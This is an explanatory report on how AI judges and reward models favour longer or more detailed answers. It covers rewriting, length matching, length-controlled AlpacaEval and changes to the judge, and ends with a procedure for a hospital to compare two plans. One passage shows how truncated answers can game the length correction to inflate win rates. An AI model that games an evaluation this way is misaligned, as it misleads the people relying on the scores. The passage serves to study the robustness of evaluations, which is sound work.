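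Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting every text twice. If the original is long, a language model shortens it and then lengthens the short version again. The evaluator compares the two rewrites, so both texts have been through the model and neither has the original's typing errors. To test the method, they put typing errors into film reviews that began with a vowel and scored the reviews with a reward model. A review's first letter should not affect its score, but it appeared to when they compared the originals with each other or with a single rewrite. When they compared the two rewrites, the effect was close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about 60 dollars.

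When researchers applied the method to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than in a simple comparison of long and short answers. They conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. However, the method assumes that the unintended changes are the same whether a text is lengthened or shortened. This is doubtful for detail, since a model may add a fact when it lengthens a text and drop one when it shortens it. The measured effect of length would then include the value of those facts.

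### Two plans, four comparisons

A judge that sees both versions of one plan side by side may notice that they are the same plan and treat them differently from two real options. The hospital can avoid this by comparing each version of the reminder plan with each version of the joint clinics plan. The table shows invented results, where plan A is the reminders and plan B is the clinics. Each figure is the share of comparisons that A wins, averaged over both orders of presentation.

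| | B short | B long |
|---|---|---|
| A short | 50% | 33% |
| A long | 70% | 52% |

If the hospital had compared only the long description of A with the short one of B, it would have thought A clearly better. With all four results, it can measure how much each plan gains from a longer description:

- A gains 20 points when B is short (from 50 to 70 percent).
- A gains 19 points when B is long (from 33 to 52 percent).
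- B gains 17 points when A is short (from 50 to 67 percent).
- B gains 18 points when A is long (from 30 to 48 percent).

The average detail effect is

$$\frac{20 + 19 + 17 + 18}{4} = 18.5 \text{ points}.$$

The two results for equal lengths cancel out of this average, so half the difference between 70 and 33 percent gives the same answer. They are still worth collecting, because A's win rates of 50 and 52 percent show that the judge has almost no preference between the plans when the descriptions are equally long. They also let us check the Bradley–Terry model. The model gives a $c$ of about 0.78 when fitted to only the two unequal comparisons, and it predicts that A wins 52 percent of the time at equal length, close to both results. If A had won 80 percent of the comparisons between long descriptions, a single detail effect would have been a poor summary, because the longer description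 would have helped A much more than B.

The hospital would need a fair number of comparisons. With 100 independent verdicts in each cell, the 95 percent margin of error on the 18.5-point figure is about 6 points. Asking the same judge about the same two descriptions 100 times shows how much its answers vary, but not whether it treats other plans the same way. To find that out, the hospital has to repeat the design with many pairs of plans.

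The 18.5 points are all bias if the long descriptions add only empty phrases, but partly justified if they add a relevant study. In that case, the hospital could give the same four comparisons to experts who can check the added facts, with different experts for each cell. If the experts' average effect were 6 points, the other 12.5 points would be bias, assuming the experts don't favor long descriptions themselves.

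## How can the level of detail be made equal across options?

The four comparisons let the hospital measure how much a longer description helps each plan. The hospital could also try to remove the advantage by describing both plans in equal detail. This usually means giving both the same number of words, but support theory suggests a different standard.

### Equal factors

Suppose fuller descriptions multiply the support of plan $A$ by $k_A$ and the support of plan $B$ by $k_B$. The judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ becomes

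$$P(A,B) = \frac{k_A\,s(A)}{k_A\,s(A) + k_B\,s(B)}.$$

If added detail multiplies the support for both options by the same factor, the verdict stays the same. Say the reminders and the joint clinics each start with a support of 3. If fuller descriptions raise both to 4, the probability of reminders is still 0.50. If they raise the reminders to 4 but the clinics only to 3.3, that probability becomes $4/(4+3.3) \approx 0.55$.

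Two descriptions of the same length can easily add different amounts of support. Twenty words on ways to send a reminder may add a lot, while twenty words on medical specialists may add almost nothing if the reader had already thought of them all.

Adding equally strong points to both plans doesn't work either if one plan starts ahead. With supports of 6 and 3, the stronger plan has a probability of 0.67. Adding one unit to each gives 7 and 4, and the probability falls to 0.64.

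Equal factors only preserve the original verdict, which may have been wrong. If the short description of the reminders left out more of the plan's merits than the short description of the clinics did, the rise from 0.50 to 0.55 is a correction. A better aim is to describe both plans so fully that another true and relevant detail would no longer change the verdict.

There seems to be no direct test of this argument on AI judges. But it should hold for any judge whose verdicts fit the Bradley–Terry model, since that model has the same form.

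### Rewriting to a length budget

Most evaluators equalize the number of words, because a program can count them. Zarei and colleagues did this with summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, written by four language models. Each summary was supposed to be a tenth as long as its article. Just asking the models for that many words didn't work well. GPT-OSS-120b came within 10 percent of the target in 60 percent of its first drafts, and GLM-4.5-Air in only 7 percent.

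The researchers therefore had a program count the words in every draft. If the count was more than 10 percent off target, the model received the count, the target and the difference, and rewrote its draft. After five failed drafts, the model started over with a lower stated limit. The average number of drafts per summary ranged from 1.4 for GPT-OSS-120b to 5.1 for GLM-4.5-Air, and the 800 summaries took about 2,750 drafts. Only four summaries missed the target range after 100 drafts, and all four were within 17 percent of the target.

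Four AI judges compared the summaries before and after this treatment. The longer summary won 74 percent of the decided pairs before the treatment and 57 percent after it. On average, the winner was 13 or 14 words longer than the loser before and about 1 word longer after.

The remaining preference for the longer summary has several possible explanations. The lengths still differed, since one summary could be 10 percent over the target and the other 10 percent under. If the difference was about as large when the longer summary won as when it lost, we can estimate it from the winner's average lead:

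$$(0.57 - 0.43)\,g \approx 1 \text{ word}, \qquad g \approx 7 \text{ words}.$$

Seven words are enough for an extra fact, which would be a good reason to prefer the longer summary. They could also trigger a remaining verbosity bias. Or the models that wrote close to the upper limit may have been better at choosing what to include. No people judged these summaries, so the study can't separate these explanations.

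For the same reason, the fall of 17 points doesn't measure how much bias the treatment removed. The median first draft by GLM-4.5-Air was only 23 percent of the target length. A summary that short must leave out a lot, so the longer one often deserved to win. When a draft was too short, the model was also invited to add important details, which probably made the summary better as well as longer.

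Zarei and colleagues note that summaries of equal length can still cover different amounts of information. The judges still had trouble assessing informativeness, even when they could declare ties and wrote an analysis of each summary first. Swapping the order of the summaries changed their verdicts on informativeness in 42.7 percent of cases (the median across judges and prompt layouts), compared with 4.0 percent for fluency.

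*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measured how much bias toward more informative answers remains when answers are the same length. It calculated the bias as a judge's accuracy when the right answer is more informative, minus its accuracy when the wrong answer is more informative. Most of this gap remained after length was equalized, falling from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

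The same researchers also had the judge first write a corrected answer, which is as informative as the two candidates but fixes whatever conflicts with the image. The judge then compares both candidates with that answer. This reduced the bias by up to 17 percent. This method depends on the judge being able to check the details, which it can do with an image. To correct the hospital's plans, the judge would need the hospital's records.

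*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends an easier method, cutting the longer answer to the length of the shorter one plus 20 percent. This is risky for plans, because the costs or safeguards may come at the end. The judges in Soumik's study nearly always preferred a complete answer to a shortened copy, so cutting the longer plan could put it at a disadvantage. Rewriting takes more work, but the writer can keep what matters most.

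### Opponents of the same length

AlpacaEval compares every chatbot's answer to a request with the same reference answer by GPT-4, and these reference answers average 363 words. Hu and colleagues' version, AdapAlpaca, leaves the chatbot's answer unchanged and compares it with a reference answer of similar length. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each of the 805 requests: one of up to 200 words, one of 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. AdapAlpaca compares a 150-word answer with the shortest reference and a 700-word answer with the fourth. This requires 4,025 reference answers, but evaluators can reuse them for every chatbot.

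The table shows how often each of three versions of GPT-4's answers beat the reference. The last column applies a statistical correction for length, which we explain below.

| Version of the answer | Usual reference, GPT-4 as judge | Usual reference, people | Matched reference, GPT-4 as judge | Matched reference, people | Usual reference, GPT-4 as judge, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
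| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

With matched references, GPT-4 and people differed by about 1 point, compared with 3 to 5 before. The gap between the concise and detailed versions also shrank, from 50 to 27 points with GPT-4 as the judge and from 51 to 26 with people. About half of the gap remained, perhaps because each length range is wide, so a 30-word answer can still be compared with a 190-word reference.

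Length matching also changes how much a chatbot seems to improve with training. Direct preference optimization, a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, tends to make answers longer. After this training, the average answer from the largest TÜLU 2 model grew from 184 to 267 words. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the usual reference answers and by 7.0 points against reference answers matched for length. The smallest TÜLU 2 model gained 4.7 points against the usual answers and 3.2 against the matched ones.

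Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a reference keeps its quality when its length changes. If GPT-4 had to pad a simple answer to reach 800 words, long answers would be judged against a weak reference. Answers of different lengths are also judged against different references, so their win rates are hard to compare. The hospital could write a standard plan in several lengths and compare each of its own plans with the version of matching length, but it would learn only indirectly which of its two plans is better.

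### Correcting the win rate

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* estimates what a chatbot's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference answers. It first fits a formula to the judge's verdicts, which gives the probability that chatbot $m$ beats the reference model $b$ on request $x$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

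Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the general difference between the two models. In the second term, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference in length, $\mathrm{sd}$ is the standard deviation of these differences, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so another 100 words matter less when one answer is already much longer than the other. The last term accounts for some requests being harder than others.

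The second step is to set the length term to zero and calculate the win rate again. Suppose the models differ by 0.2, $\phi$ is 0.5, the answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, and the request has no effect. The uncorrected win probability is $\sigma(0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.76) \approx 0.64$, and the corrected one is $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55$.

The correction makes it much harder to win by writing more. When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent without the correction, but only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent with it.

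But the correction creates another way to cheat. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were clearly good and about as long as the reference. The formula attributed the very poor results to length and raised the win rate from 3.7 percent to 25.9 percent. Limiting how large $\phi$ can become reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 percent. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers, was much easier to exploit, with a gain of 40.8 points.

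Hu and colleagues criticize the corrected win rates for being far from people's votes. For the three versions in the table, the average difference is 16 points when people compare the answers with the usual references, but those votes also reflect length, which the corrected rate is meant to exclude. When people compare the answers with matched references, which is a fairer test, the average difference is 6 points. The largest is nearly 10 points, for the detailed, relevant and logical answers, where the correction may have removed real quality along with length.

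The correction assumes that evaluators want to compare answers as if they were equally long, and it treats anything correlated with length as an effect of length. Simpler corrections have the same weakness. On multiple-choice questions about images, Atabuzzaman and colleagues tried two, one of which divides each option's log-probability by a power of its length. Both helped when the right option was shorter and hurt when it was longer, and the average gain was small or negative.

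Alternatively, an evaluator could remove only the extra credit for length that an AI judge gives compared with people. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated ratings of requests written by language learners. Both people and the AI judge gave longer requests higher scores, but the AI judge's scores rose by 0.23 points more than people's for every 9.5 extra words. Subtracting this excess would leave people's own preference for length in place, and each new kind of task would need some human ratings.

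These corrections suit evaluators who have hundreds of answers from each source. They are little help to a hospital choosing between two plans, because one pair of descriptions isn't enough to estimate the effect of length.

### Changing the judge

Another approach is to make the judge itself respond less to length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this by changing the internal calculations of five reward models. Before a reward model gives an answer a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers took correct answers to mathematics questions, which averaged 171 words, and expanded versions of the same answers, which averaged 477. The difference between the average $h$ of the long and the short answers gave them a direction $p$, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed this direction from every answer before the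 model calculated its score:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^{\top} h)\,p.$$

On a broader set of tasks, the correlation between score and length in the oldest model fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models hardly changed, going from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

Several of the newer models penalized long answers instead, sometimes so much that they preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had trained them to avoid verbosity bias and seem to have overcorrected. A length penalty would have made these models worse, but removing the direction made them slightly more favorable to long answers. It also raised their average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent when they picked the best of 64 answers to a math question. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which people who use a commercial judge over the internet normally don't have.

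Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, instead trained judges on examples of bias. GPT-4o wrote additional wrong answers that emphasized a misleading feature, such as length or concrete detail. The researchers then rewarded the judge, a small Qwen model, for each correct verdict. To test it, they either gave the wrong answer a misleading feature and weakened that feature in the right answer, or added a distraction such as a false claim that most people prefer the wrong answer. Across 12 kinds of bias, the untrained judge changed 26.9 percent of its correct verdicts to wrong ones. Training reduced this to 20.7 percent without the misleading examples and 10.8 percent with them. Including the misleading examples also lowered the judge's scores on four general tests by 0.7 to 3.7 points.

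However, the trained judge may have learned to mark answers down for detail. It was right 72.1 percent of the time on the original pairs and 77.4 percent after the researchers added the misleading features, whereas a judge that merely ignored these features should do about equally well on both. During training, long and concrete answers of this kind were always wrong, so the judge could earn rewards by treating length and concreteness as signs of error. It might then penalize a hospital plan that is detailed because somebody worked it out properly.

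Choosing a better judge may be easier than training one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed only 10.2 percent of its correct verdicts in the same test, about as few as the specially trained Qwen model. It changed 1.7 percent for concrete details alone, while GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 45.5 percent and Auto-J, an older model trained specifically for judging, changed 75.1 percent.

Having the judge reason before its verdict can also help. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested a small Qwen model with its reasoning mode on and off. They used pairs of answers in which one was verifiably right, and had another model lengthen the wrong one. Reasoning raised the judge's consistency from 73.9 to 83.5 percent and took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Because the researchers lengthened only wrong answers, a judge that had just started to favor shorter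 answers would also have improved.

In Soumik's test, by contrast, GPT-4o favored expanded answers only when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Jayarao and colleagues used pairs in which the judge could find an error by reasoning. Soumik's pairs were not meant to differ in quality, so a judge reasoning about which answer was better may have based its choice on the extra detail. The hospital's plans may be closer to Soumik's pairs, since neither plan contains an error that a judge could find by reasoning alone.

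### A procedure for the hospital

With only two plans, the hospital's best option is to rewrite the descriptions. It could do so in six steps.

1. Write a common template with the same headings for both plans.
2. Ask the staff who proposed each plan for any missing facts. If nobody knows something, write "not decided".
3. Name the components of each plan by the same rule, for example the three most common ones followed by "or another".
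4. Give a reason for and a reason against each plan.
5. Write a short and a long version of each description, and have somebody else check every statement against the facts the staff supplied.
6. Have the judge compare each version of one plan with each version of the other, in both orders and with ties allowed.

The long versions might look like this:

| Heading | Reminders | Joint clinics |
|---|---|---|
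| Action | Send patients a reminder of their appointment | Let patients see several specialists in one visit |
| Components | Post, telephone, text message or another means | Surgeon, radiologist, cancer doctor or another specialist |
| Reason for | Patients who remember in time can cancel, so somebody else gets the slot | Patients don't have to wait for a separate appointment with each specialist |
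| Reason against | Some reminders will arrive too late | All the specialists must be free at the same time |
| Evidence | Reminded patients were 23 percent more likely to attend in one review, but ten clinics saw almost no change in missed appointments | Waits for lung surgery may have fallen by as much as 27 percent, but the hospital made another change at the same time |
| Staff needed | Not decided | Not decided |

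The common headings make it harder to describe one plan's advantages and leave out the other's. They don't guarantee equal factors, because one plan may have more overlooked merits under the same heading. The choice of components also matters, because people give lower probabilities to lists of weak, atypical examples and higher ones to varied lists. The hospital therefore shouldn't name telegrams for one plan and the most obvious specialists for the other. It should also avoid narrowing only one plan, for example by specifying text messages two days ahead while describing the clinics in general terms.

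Researchers have tested some of these steps much better than others.

| Step | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Common template | Inferred from support theory |
| Components named by the same rule | Inferred from support theory and experiments with people |
| Reasons for and against both plans | Partly tested. Arguments clearly move AI ratings, but showing both sides also narrowed the gap between correct and wrong answers |
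| Checking for invented facts | Partly tested. Language models do make changes that nobody requested when they rewrite a text |
| Equal length | Tested on summaries and chatbot answers, where it weakened the link between length and winning |
| Both orders, with ties allowed | Tested. Swapping the order exposes inconsistent verdicts, although allowing ties doesn't always reduce them |
| Short and long versions of each plan | Tested as a way to measure bias, but apparently not as a way to choose between plans |

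Shortening the descriptions removes more information from some than from others. Forty words may be enough to describe the reminders but too few to explain how the joint clinics would coordinate their specialists. If that coordination is the main reason the clinics would work, giving both plans the same forty-word limit favors the reminders. The hospital should therefore decide which facts the choice depends on before it sets a limit, and make the limit long enough to cover those facts for the more complicated plan.

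Expanding a description has the opposite danger, because it can add invented merits to a weak plan. Zarei and colleagues' models could lengthen a summary with true details from the article, but a vague plan has no such source. A language model that expands it may add a trained coordinator, a budget and a backup system that nobody has proposed, and the judge would then assess a better plan than the one on offer. The missing facts should therefore come from the staff, and "not decided" should remain in the text. That phrase may count against the plan, which is fair if the hospital needs the answer before it can go ahead.

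Running the judge costs little. Soumik paid about 0.1 cents for a comparison in both orders with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4. At those prices, the four comparisons in the last step would cost between 0.4 and 6 cents, though longer descriptions would cost more. Most of the expense is staff time spent collecting and checking facts.

If the same plan wins when both descriptions are short and when both are long, the hospital has some reason to trust the verdict, even if unequal descriptions can reverse it. If one plan wins the short comparison and the other wins the long one, the hospital should remove the added facts from the long descriptions one at a time and repeat the comparison to find out which ones changed the verdict. People who know the hospital can then decide whether those facts are true and important enough to settle the choice.
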